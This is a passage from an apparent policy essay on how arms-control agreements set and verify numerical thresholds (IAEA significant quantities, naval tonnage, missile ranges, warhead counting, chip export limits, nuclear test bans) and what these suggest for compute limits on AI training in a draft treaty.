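The 10.6 result does not show that Iran has ten bombs or has decided to build one. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the stock could allow as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make weapons, but that this did not mean it had one. The 60% material was also a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which Iran would first have to turn into metal. The IAEA's conversion table gives one to three weeks for such compounds,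 but only if every other part of the bomb is ready, and counting uranium does not show whether it is.

The count also depends on inspectors' access. The IAEA (2026) says it reminded Iran in July 2025 that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, so verification was already overdue. By 13 November 2026, about seventeen months after the last inspections of the enrichment plants, inspectors still could not establish where the stock was or what condition it was in. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, reports that Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. The figure of 10.6 therefore describes the stock in June 2025, and nobody outside Iran can say how accurate it still is.

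### The objection that the figures are too high

Cochran and Paine (1995) argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium* that the IAEA's values were technically indefensible. Both worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of conventional explosive. Cochran and Paine calculated that 3 kg in the same 1945 design would still have produced an explosion of 1,000 tons, enough for severe blast damage across about 40 city blocks. They estimated that a highly skilled designer could get the same yield from about 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium.

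They proposed cutting the significant quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They also argued that the threshold should be well below the amount in one bomb, because a state could collect enough for a bomb by taking a little from each of several plants.

The IAEA did not really dispute the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told a reporter in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. Inspections then cost about $68 million a year, and he thought lower thresholds could easily double that. In the agency's formal reply, Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, wrote that it had reviewed the values repeatedly, considering the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found too little reason to change them. He added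 that inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of any size, even one below 8 kg.

Other specialists were divided. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium figure lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, accepted that expert designers could use less material but doubted that terrorists could, and he called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". According to Moore, the US Department of Energy now uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same.

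Cochran and Paine have the stronger technical argument, since even their estimate for an unsophisticated design is well below 8 kg. Their choice of 1 kg is harder to defend as a standard for every state, because it assumes an expert designer and a small explosion. Their figure for uranium would put Iran's stock at about 88 significant quantities, and few people would read that as 88 usable bombs. The present values have survived largely because member states prefer not to pay for the added safeguards that lower values would require.

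### When measurement error exceeds a significant quantity

Even 8 kg is too small for inspectors to measure reliably at some plants. In a reprocessing plant, some of the plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks or leaves with the waste, so the operator's books never match the measured stock exactly. Cochran puts the mismatch at 0.5 to 1% of the plant's throughput.

A large plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year handles 8,000 kg of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities, since about 1% of the fuel is plutonium. A mismatch of 0.5 to 1% is 40 to 80 kg a year, or five to ten significant quantities. At 1%, a state could remove 8 kg in a little over five weeks without exceeding the normal error, and at 0.5% it would need about ten weeks. At a pilot plant a tenth of the size, it would take one to two years.

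With a lower threshold, the same measurement error would exceed the limit sooner. Cochran and Paine describe a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium, where 15 kg a year gets stuck in the equipment and the operator can measure it only to within 10%. The uncertainty takes about five years to approach 8 kg, but it passes 1 kg in the first year. Under their proposal, the IAEA would then have to ask the operator to stop production and clean out the equipment. An industry official objected that such standards would make plutonium fuel uneconomic. Cochran replied that the world would be better off without such materials in commerce, but that safeguards had to be adequate if companies insisted on using them.

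Besides weighing material, inspectors use cameras and seals, which can reveal a theft that the material accounts would not show. Cochran and Paine accept that these help, but doubt that they would reveal a carefully planned theft by the plant's own operator. The same industry official said in 1994 that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the concern is about thefts too small to notice. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, questions whether the NPT should protect fuel-making as "peaceful" at all if inspectors cannot detect diversion in time.

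### What makes nuclear material a good stand-in

Despite these problems, nuclear material has two advantages that few other stand-ins share. Physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb, and even Cochran and Paine's most skilled designer needs about a kilogram of plutonium. Matter is also conserved, so if 8 kg is missing from the books, it must be somewhere, possibly still in the pipes.

The material is also scarce. Highly enriched uranium does not occur in nature, and almost no plutonium does, so a state has to build large or specialised plants to make them, or obtain them from someone who has. These plants leave detectable traces. Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have wiped surfaces in enrichment plants and analysed the particles, which can reveal enrichment above the declared level.

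This works much better once inspectors are inside a facility. Accounting under the 1971 agreement focused on what states declared, and in 1991 inspectors with a Security Council mandate discovered the full extent of Iraq's secret efforts to make fissile material. States responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gave the IAEA more information and wider access. Secret plants are still hard to find. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would cover about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts.

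The number also needs little updating. The uranium values in the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, from 1980, are still in use. Cochran and Paine called the values outdated, but by their own account American designers knew the relevant techniques by the early 1950s, so if 8 kg is too high today, it was also too high when the advisers proposed it.

FLOP shares only some of these properties. A very large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, which are scarce, and engineers can calculate how much compute it uses. But nobody has found a physical minimum for the compute a given capability requires, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the amount, so a threshold in FLOP becomes outdated much faster than one in kilograms. Computation is also not a conserved quantity. When a run ends, the chips are free for other work and no residue remains for an inspector to swab. The model weights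 remain, but their file size does not reveal how much compute was used to train them. An inspector would have to reconstruct the total from operating records, power use or monitoring equipment on the chips.

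## Setting numerical limits and counting rules: ships, missiles, bombers and chips

Unlike the IAEA's significant quantity, the numbers in many other agreements are limits, for example on the weight of warships, the range of missiles and the size of nuclear tests. Ships and missiles can be almost any size, so drafters had to choose a figure and a way of measuring. Engineers then designed ships and missiles to fit those figures, and their designs are probably the best evidence of how AI developers would respond to a numerical limit.

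### Warship tonnage after 1922

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. They needed a common measure of size because each navy measured displacement differently. Displacement is the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. The treaty (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924) uses "standard displacement", the weight of the complete ship, crewed and ready for sea with ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans, since they could carry more of it without using up their allowance.

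No new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped each navy's total, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The largest allowance was enough for fifteen ships of the maximum size. The drafters listed by name the existing ships each navy could keep, which let Britain keep the *Hood*, although it displaced 41,200 tons.

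Warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers could not exceed 10,000 tons, and new ones could not carry guns larger than 8 inches. A ship that exceeded either limit counted as a capital ship, so a navy could not classify a small ship with battleship guns as a cruiser. But the treaty did not cap how many ships a navy could build within these limits.

Most cruisers of the time were much smaller than 10,000 tons. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers close to that maximum, with 8-inch guns. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped cruiser tonnage for Britain, the United States and Japan, with separate totals for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches and those without. Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on each ship, then replaced them with 8-inch guns a few years later, after it had left the treaty system.

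A plainer mistake was to define aircraft carriers as only ships of more than 10,000 tons. Smaller carriers did not count towards a navy's total, and Japan designed the *Ryujo* to stay below the threshold. The London treaty closed the gap by redefining a carrier as a ship built exclusively to carry aircraft "whatever its displacement", as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records.

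Nobody inspected the tonnage. Each government simply told the others a new ship's standard displacement, along with its length, width and draught (the depth of hull under water). The dimensions provide a rough check on the weight, but only a rough one. Suppose a cruiser is 600 feet long and 60 feet wide at the waterline, and that its hull fills 70% of that rectangle. Seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet per ton, so one extra foot of draught means:

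600 × 60 × 0.7 = 25,200 cubic feet of water

25,200 ÷ 35 = 720 tons

A government could hide tonnage equal to about 7% of the 10,000-ton limit by understating a ship's draught by one foot. A rival's naval attaché who saw the ship in harbour could hardly prove it, because the ship would be carrying an unknown amount of fuel, which the definition excluded.

Several navies exceeded the tonnage limits. Italy's *Zara* and Japan's *Myoko* class cruisers were well above the 10,000-ton limit. Germany accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a 1935 agreement with Britain and then built the *Bismarck* at more than 40,000 tons. The United States was more open, relying on a clause in the Washington treaty that let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships. The US Navy claimed the extra 3,000 tons for two unfinished battlecruisers that it was converting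 into carriers under a special limit of 33,000 tons.

These excesses were fairly small compared with what the treaty achieved. It stopped most battleship construction for over a decade, and rivals could verify that by counting hulls. A navy could hide an extra thousand tons in a cruiser, which made the ship somewhat better, but it could not have hidden an extra battleship. States therefore complied with the limits on numbers much better than with the limits on weight.

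### Trading payload for range

Seven industrial countries started the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 as an informal arrangement among exporting states. Its strictest controls apply to Category I, which includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Exporters are to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these, according to the MTCR handbook. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg. Other systems with a range of 300 km fall into Category II, where governments have more discretion (MTCR 2017). These are listed because chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less than nuclear ones.

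A missile does not have a single range and a single payload. With a lighter load, the same rocket flies further. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, the speed at burnout is

*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁)

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass at launch and *m*₁ the mass once the fuel is gone. Over short distances, the greatest range is about *v*² ÷ *g*, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared.

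A hypothetical missile weighs 1,000 kg empty, carries 2,000 kg of fuel and has an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second. With an 800 kg payload, its mass falls from 3,800 to 1,800 kg as the fuel burns, its burnout speed is about 1,640 metres per second and its range is about 275 km. With a 500 kg payload, its mass falls from 3,500 to 1,500 kg, its burnout speed is about 1,860 metres per second and its range is about 354 km. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise "800 kg to 275 km", which is below 300 km, but the missile belongs in Category I because it can carry a 500 kg payload farther than 300 km.

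Officials must therefore consider the ability to trade payload for range when they assess an export. MTCR's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* warns that this capability may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications and can be harder to determine for an unmanned aircraft than for a ballistic missile. South Africa's export rules contain the same clause.

Manufacturers still aim for specifications just below the limits. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia stated a range of 290 km for their joint BrahMos cruise missile, and India began testing longer-range versions after it joined the MTCR in 2016. The trade-off clause makes it harder to disguise a missile's capability, but each government applies the clause to its own exports, using its own estimates.

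### The 500-kilometre line in the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987). It exempted missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

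An observer cannot tell a missile's range by looking at it, so the drafters wrote rules for assigning one. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, and a new cruise missile's was the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. The difference makes sense because a cruise missile is a small pilotless aeroplane that can turn back or land early, so the length of a test flight may show little about how far it can go. But the cruise missile rule was much harder to check, because a rival can follow a ballistic test with radar and satellites, while fuel capacity and engine efficiency depend on what is inside the missile.

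The ballistic rule also had a weakness, since a single long flight could take a missile out of the banned range. Russia flew its RS-26 about 2,000 km in some tests, but one flight of slightly more than 5,500 km made it an intercontinental missile for treaty purposes, so it counted towards the limits on strategic missiles instead of being banned.

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The US State Department found Russia in violation in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied the violation, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile had a range of 480 km.

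According to the United States, Russia used an exception in the treaty that let a party test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the launcher was used only for tests. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well past 500 km from a fixed launcher, then to shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

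The American account is plausible, and the NATO allies accepted it, but the United States published little of the intelligence behind it. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and no one could tell how far a missile would fly by looking at its canister. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Russia had long complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

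### Counting warheads that nobody can see

Satellite images show missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, therefore froze the number of missile launchers. Both countries responded by putting more warheads on each missile, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets. Both arsenals grew a great deal while the number of launchers stayed within the agreement.

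The next agreement, SALT II of 1979, still limited launchers but classified them by flight tests. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by The American Presidency Project, allowed each side 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 later, of which at most 1,200 could be missiles with MIRVs. If a party had tested a type of launcher with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as having them, even a silo that held a single-warhead missile. The treaty also forbade testing or deploying an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. SALT II never entered into force, although both governments said for several years that they would respect it.

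The START treaty of 1991 went further and assigned every missile a number of warheads. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 "attributed" warheads, according to the text in the US State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. For existing missile types, the parties recorded an agreed number in a database. A new type counted as carrying the most warheads its owner had flight-tested it with.

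START's drafters anticipated several ways around this. A missile releases its warheads one after another from a small manoeuvring platform, and in a test the platform could perform the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead without releasing one. START counted each of these mock releases as a warhead.

A state could also test a powerful missile with a single light warhead and add more in a crisis. START therefore set a minimum warhead count for some new missile types, based on throw-weight, the weight that a missile can send towards its targets. The minimum was 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. For a hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 3,000 kg and a lightest tested warhead of 350 kg, 1,200 ÷ 350 ≈ 3.4, so the missile counts as carrying at least three warheads even if its owner has only tested it with one.

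A state that had removed warheads from its missiles could ask for a lower count, with the total reduction capped at 1,250 warheads across its forces. For Minuteman III missiles, the United States had to destroy the old warhead platform and fit a new one, so that putting the warheads back would take time.

START's counting rules were more generous for bombers. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads for the first 150 aircraft, and each Soviet one counted as eight for the first 180. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead.

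The New START treaty of 2010 reversed part of this. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The parties now counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors visited bases to confirm the declared figures. Every deployed bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it carried.

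The Hindu described a photograph of a B-52 bomber with its full nuclear load of 14 cruise missiles and six bombs. At a base with 22 such aircraft, the bombers could carry 440 weapons in total.

Under New START: 22 × 1 = 22 warheads

Under START, if all 22 were equipped for cruise missiles: 22 × 10 = 220 warheads

At full capacity: 22 × 20 = 440 warheads

The distortion was smaller for a whole country, because most deployed warheads were on missiles. The first American declaration under New START gave 1,800 deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* estimated that about 500 were on land-based missiles and 1,152 on submarines, which leaves 148 for the bombers. It put the real number of weapons at the bomber bases at 300 or less:

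Counted: 500 + 1,152 + 148 = 1,800

Real, at most: 500 + 1,152 + 300 = 1,952

By this estimate, the official total was at most about 150 warheads too low. Before the treaty took effect, the Federation of American Scientists had estimated a much larger gap, with about 1,650 American warheads under the new rule and 2,100 in reality. A country could also widen the gap deliberately by replacing a missile warhead with an extra weapon on a bomber that already counted as one warhead. This would lower its official total without reducing its arsenal.

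### Why governments accepted a false number

Russia's refusal to allow inspections explains why the parties counted each bomber as a fixed number of warheads, but not why that number was one. American officials said they had wanted to count the bombers' real weapons, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), an independent website on the Russian arsenal, found this explanation incomplete, since the parties could have counted each bomber as ten warheads without inspecting the bunkers.

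Strategy partly explains why New START counts so few warheads per bomber. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and its crew can turn back, so it is less suited to a surprise attack than a missile. START had already favoured bombers for that reason, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that New START's rule was not a fundamental departure. The low count was also convenient for both governments because it let them announce larger cuts than they had to make.

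Both parties also understood the error. Satellites could still track the number of Russian bombers, and fifteen years of inspections under START had taught the United States much about what each type could carry. An American analyst could therefore use the official figure to estimate a reasonable range for the real one. With a declaration that could not be verified, even a true one, the analyst would not have known the size or direction of any error.

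The 2002 Moscow Treaty (SORT) limited US and Russian strategic warheads without defining which ones counted. As a result, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Treaty* (2010) notes, there was "no agreed accounting". The United States counted the warheads it considered operationally deployed, including those at bomber bases. Its figure was arguably more accurate than New START's, but Russia did not have to count the same way, and neither side had a right to check the other's count.

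Overcounting and undercounting create different incentives. START often counted more warheads than a missile carried, so states accepted some inspection and destruction of equipment to prove the lower figure. New START undercounted the weapons on bombers, and states had no reason to correct that. If a drafter must choose between the two errors, overcounting is usually safer. An AI treaty could, for instance, attribute to each data centre the largest training run its chips could complete in a year, regardless of their actual use. Operators who mostly run inference would then have a reason to invite inspectors in.

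New START expired on 5 February 2026. NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026) reports that the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons under the treaty, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but President Trump did not formally respond, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was still no replacement six months later. The treaty's counting rules had worked, but they were not enough to preserve it once the governments disagreed about whether China should join.

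### Chips designed to fit under export thresholds

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Under its main test, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits. The first was on processing performance, calculated as operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, because a chip can process short numbers faster than long ones. The second was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, which matters because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of them.

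Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, could no longer freely sell its A100 chip to Chinese customers. Within weeks it offered them the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower connection to other chips. It later made the H800 from its more powerful H100 in much the same way. Both were lawful exports because a chip only had to fall below one part of the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on H800s, and its engineers wrote software to make better use of the slower connections.

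The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that met both of its thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing either measure, and it reduced the one that mattered less to its customers. The Washington treaty avoided this flaw by counting a vessel as a capital ship if it exceeded the limit on either weight or gun size, so a designer had to stay within both.

In October 2023 the department removed the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It kept a limit on processing power and added one on performance density, roughly processing power divided by chip area. Without a density limit, a company could have sold several small chips that together did the work of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, with much less processing power but very fast access to memory, and sold it in China until the government required a licence for it in April 2025. Chinese companies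 could also rent more powerful chips in other countries.

Every limit in these cases moved effort towards something it did not restrict, from battleships to cruisers, from launchers to warheads, and from connection speed to memory. This need not defeat the limit's purpose. A navy with more cruisers and fewer battleships may well be less threatening, and so may an air force whose bombers carry more of its country's warheads. The H20 is a more troubling case, because the 2023 rule had directed Nvidia's engineers towards a kind of chip that was becoming more valuable for advanced AI. Fast memory is particularly useful for inference, and developers were then relying more on inference, both to run models and to generate the attempts that are rewarded in post-training.

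## Banning an event: nuclear explosions and training runs

A treaty can also forbid an act instead of an object. Inspectors can take their time counting ships and missiles, but a nuclear test is over in an instant. A party to a test ban gives up testing, and a ceiling on training runs would be the same kind of promise. Governments have written nuclear test bans with and without a numerical limit, and both kinds ran into problems that an AI treaty would probably face too.

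### The 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1963, they had already agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. The 1974 limit hindered work on larger warheads but still allowed smaller tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the treaty as a precedent for capping the size of training runs.

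Outsiders estimated yields from seismic waves, but the same explosion sends out stronger waves in some rock than in others. In the 1980s the US government said that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit, and some seismologists replied that it was misjudging the geology. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two governments agreed on a protocol that allowed measurements at the test sites.

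That protocol also defined two or more explosions as a single test if they took place within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across, and it required the parties to add the yields together. Without this rule, a party could have set off two 100-kiloton devices side by side and called both lawful.

### The yields that five states wanted to keep

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), negotiated in Geneva from January 1994 to September 1996, has no such number. It bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", a central phrase taken from the 1963 treaty, but does not define an explosion.

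At first the vagueness suited most of the nuclear-weapon states. Johnson (2009), a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, writes in the history *Unfinished Business* that France, Russia, Britain and the United States avoided a definition so they could keep testing at low yields. The five nuclear-weapon states bargained among themselves over a list of "activities not prohibited". They were mainly interested in hydronuclear experiments, which set off a warhead's conventional explosive around so little nuclear material that a chain reaction starts but releases very little energy.

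The figures below come from reports of those private talks, because the five never discussed them openly.

| State | Largest yield it reportedly wanted to keep (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg |
| United Kingdom | about 45 kg |
| Russia | 10 tonnes |
| France | 100–300 tonnes |
| China | perhaps 500 tonnes, if there had to be a threshold |

China's figure is almost 280,000 times the American figure of 1.8 kg, which came from a safety standard. US officials considered a warhead safe if an accidental blow, such as a bullet strike, had less than a one in a million chance of causing a nuclear yield above that amount. They regarded the 1.8 kg as a margin for error and described their position as a ban with no threshold.

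France wanted a high limit because it had not yet perfected the computer simulations that could replace tests. France and Britain also asked for a right to test the safety of their warheads in "exceptional circumstances", which France thought might mean once every five or ten years. Other governments objected that nobody could distinguish a safety test from a test of a new design. France and Britain dropped the idea in April 1995.

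### How the talks arrived at zero

In June 1995 the Clinton administration debated a limit of 500 tonnes. The Pentagon supported it, and the White House's arms control director saw it as a way to end the argument among the five nuclear-weapon states. But states without nuclear weapons were no longer willing to accept any limit. In May they had agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely, and the five had promised in return to show "utmost restraint" on testing until a ban was in place. China tested a bomb within days, and a month later France announced up to eight more tests. Johnson thinks many negotiators would have tolerated hydronuclear experiments in 1994, when they still hoped to finish the test-ban treaty before the NPT decision.

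Verification, first used as an argument for allowing very small tests, also became an argument against them. In 1994 those who wanted the treaty to allow the tiniest explosions said that a ban on them would be impossible to verify. From early 1995 opponents pointed out that a permitted small test needs much the same preparations, at the same site, as a forbidden larger one, so allowing the first would help to hide the second. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, who also criticised the IAEA's significant quantities, calculated that tests of 100–200 tons would let designers study fusion in new weapons. In August JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported that tests below one kiloton would do little for the safety of existing American warheads.

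Protests and boycotts against the French tests spread that summer, and test-ban supporters sent the White House many letters. On 10 August France accepted a text that Australia had proposed in March. The next day President Clinton used the same wording to commit the United States to a "true zero yield" ban. Britain had already endorsed that wording while hoping to continue its experiments. The governments changed how they interpreted the text without changing its wording.

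Britain followed in September, and China had agreed by the end of March 1996. Russia was furious about the decision, according to Johnson, and did not formally accept it until May 1996, when its ambassador said the treaty would ban explosions "without any 'thresholds'". Clinton had attached conditions, including a well-funded programme to maintain warheads without tests and a readiness to withdraw if officials could no longer vouch for a key weapon. Russia announced very similar conditions.

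### What stayed lawful

"Zero yield" does not literally mean that no nuclear energy is released. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits can cause others to split. Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each one causes. If *k* is less than 1, the reaction dies out, and each initial split leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

splits, which is ten if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is greater than 1, the reaction grows. At 1.1, it is about 14,000 times as strong after a hundred generations.

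According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, all the major negotiating parties understand the treaty to ban supercritical experiments, which are above this dividing line, and to allow subcritical ones, which are below it. The line is a physical threshold that the parties agree on, but the treaty does not state it. In late 1995 the US Department of Energy announced subcritical tests with small amounts of weapon-grade plutonium, which dismayed several delegations.

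Computer simulation also stayed lawful, although Indonesia had proposed banning it. Germany and Sweden wanted to prohibit test preparations so that other states could act before a test took place. France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Australia objected that preparations would be hard to define and distinguish from legitimate work. Iran proposed closing the test sites, and the United States replied that they were also research laboratories.

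In the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China held out longest for an exception, which would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. The final text bans these too, but lets a review conference consider them if a party asks. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and the parties would then have to amend the treaty, before any could be allowed.

### The charge that Russia and China test in secret

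The CTBT has 187 signatories but is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China are among those that have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association argues that a state that has signed the treaty is obliged not to test, even if it has not ratified it.

In May 2019 General Robert Ashley, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield. When a reporter pressed him, he said that Russia had the capability to conduct such tests. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the accusation "a crude provocation". The State Department went further in 2020, concluding that Russia had carried out experiments that created nuclear yield, though it did not know how many, if any, had been supercritical in 2019. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear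 Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes the department's 2022 report, issued under President Biden, which said that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to meet the zero-yield standard and left the details to a classified annex.

These reports made a weaker case against China. They raised concerns about its lack of openness and said it had often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory. In November 2025, after President Trump ordered American testing "on an equal basis", Senator Tom Cotton said the CIA had concluded that both Russia and China had conducted supercritical tests. The CIA's evidence is not public. China says it has kept its moratorium.

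The treaty's monitoring network could not settle the matter. Its stations monitor seismic waves and sound in the sea and air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. In 2006, when the network was only 60% complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's small test. But the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in a 2002 study that explosions below 10 tonnes would probably go undetected, and that a state could sometimes conceal one of up to 1,000 or 2,000 tonnes. Every yield the five states had asked for falls within those ranges. The network has improved since then, but Schneider believes that a state could hide an explosion of up to 10,000 tonnes by testing in an underground cavity or a salt mine, which muffles the shock.

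The value of such tests is also unclear. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, says hydronuclear tests could at most confirm a simple design with a yield in the tens of tons, which no advanced nuclear state needs. Schneider, who wants the United States to resume testing, says they help Russia design new warheads and keep old ones reliable. He relies partly on tests with yields of up to 500 tons, far larger than the hydronuclear experiments Russian officials have described.

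### Whether a definition would have helped

Critics of the treaty argue that leaving the term undefined lets each state follow its own rule. Schneider reports that Russia apparently counts an explosion as a nuclear test only if its yield is at least one tonne. He also quotes Viktor Mikhaylov, who ran Russia's atomic energy ministry for much of the 1990s, saying in 1999 that Russia would conduct hydronuclear experiments with "practically no release of nuclear energy". If this was Russian policy, Russian laboratories could run experiments that American ones could not, while both governments claimed to comply with the same treaty language.

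Defenders answer that the record is clear. They can cite the Russian ambassador's 1996 statement and a 2017 essay in which Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, and the head of the treaty's organisation wrote that the ban applies "whatever the yield".

They can also point to states' attempts to write a definition. In June 1995 India proposed banning any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing or assembling nuclear material. Johnson notes that this text would have permitted peaceful nuclear explosions, which India said it opposed, and prohibited a type of laboratory fusion experiment that India wanted to develop. China also wanted to ban any weapon test that "releases nuclear energy", but with its exception for peaceful explosions. A longer debate over definitions would have given each state another chance to ask for an exception.

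The record is less clear than its defenders suggest. In its 1996 statement, Russia rejected thresholds for explosions but did not classify hydronuclear experiments as explosions, and Mikhaylov's phrase relies on that omission. Britain's statement ruled out test explosions that release any nuclear energy, "no matter how small", which, read literally, could also cover subcritical experiments.

A definition based on a self-sustaining chain reaction would have closed this gap without naming a yield. Russia might not have signed a treaty with that definition, and the definition would not have exposed a hidden test. The American accusations already apply that standard but lack public evidence. With a shared criterion, however, inspectors know what to measure. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear-weapon states to place neutron detectors at their old test sites. The detectors could show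 whether an experiment had sustained a chain reaction.

### What the MIRI draft counts as training

An AI treaty could hardly ban all training, because companies and universities constantly train small models to filter spam or read X-rays. The treaty therefore needs to define training and set a numerical limit on it. Scher and colleagues do both in a draft agreement that they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence.

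The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. (A gradient shows which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's error.) Like the line between subcritical and supercritical experiments, this definition depends on what happens inside the process, not its size. Inference falls outside the definition, however many chips it uses.

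The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Pre-training is the run that first sets a model's parameters, using large datasets, before anyone adapts the model to particular tasks. The draft defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training" and also includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. This matters because such models are already in circulation, and some took more computation to train than the agreement would allow.

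These definitions specify what kind of computation counts, but not where one run ends and the next begins. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's protocol had a rule for adding related explosions together, but neither the article that defines a run nor the one that limits it has such a rule for related runs.

### Where one run ends and another begins

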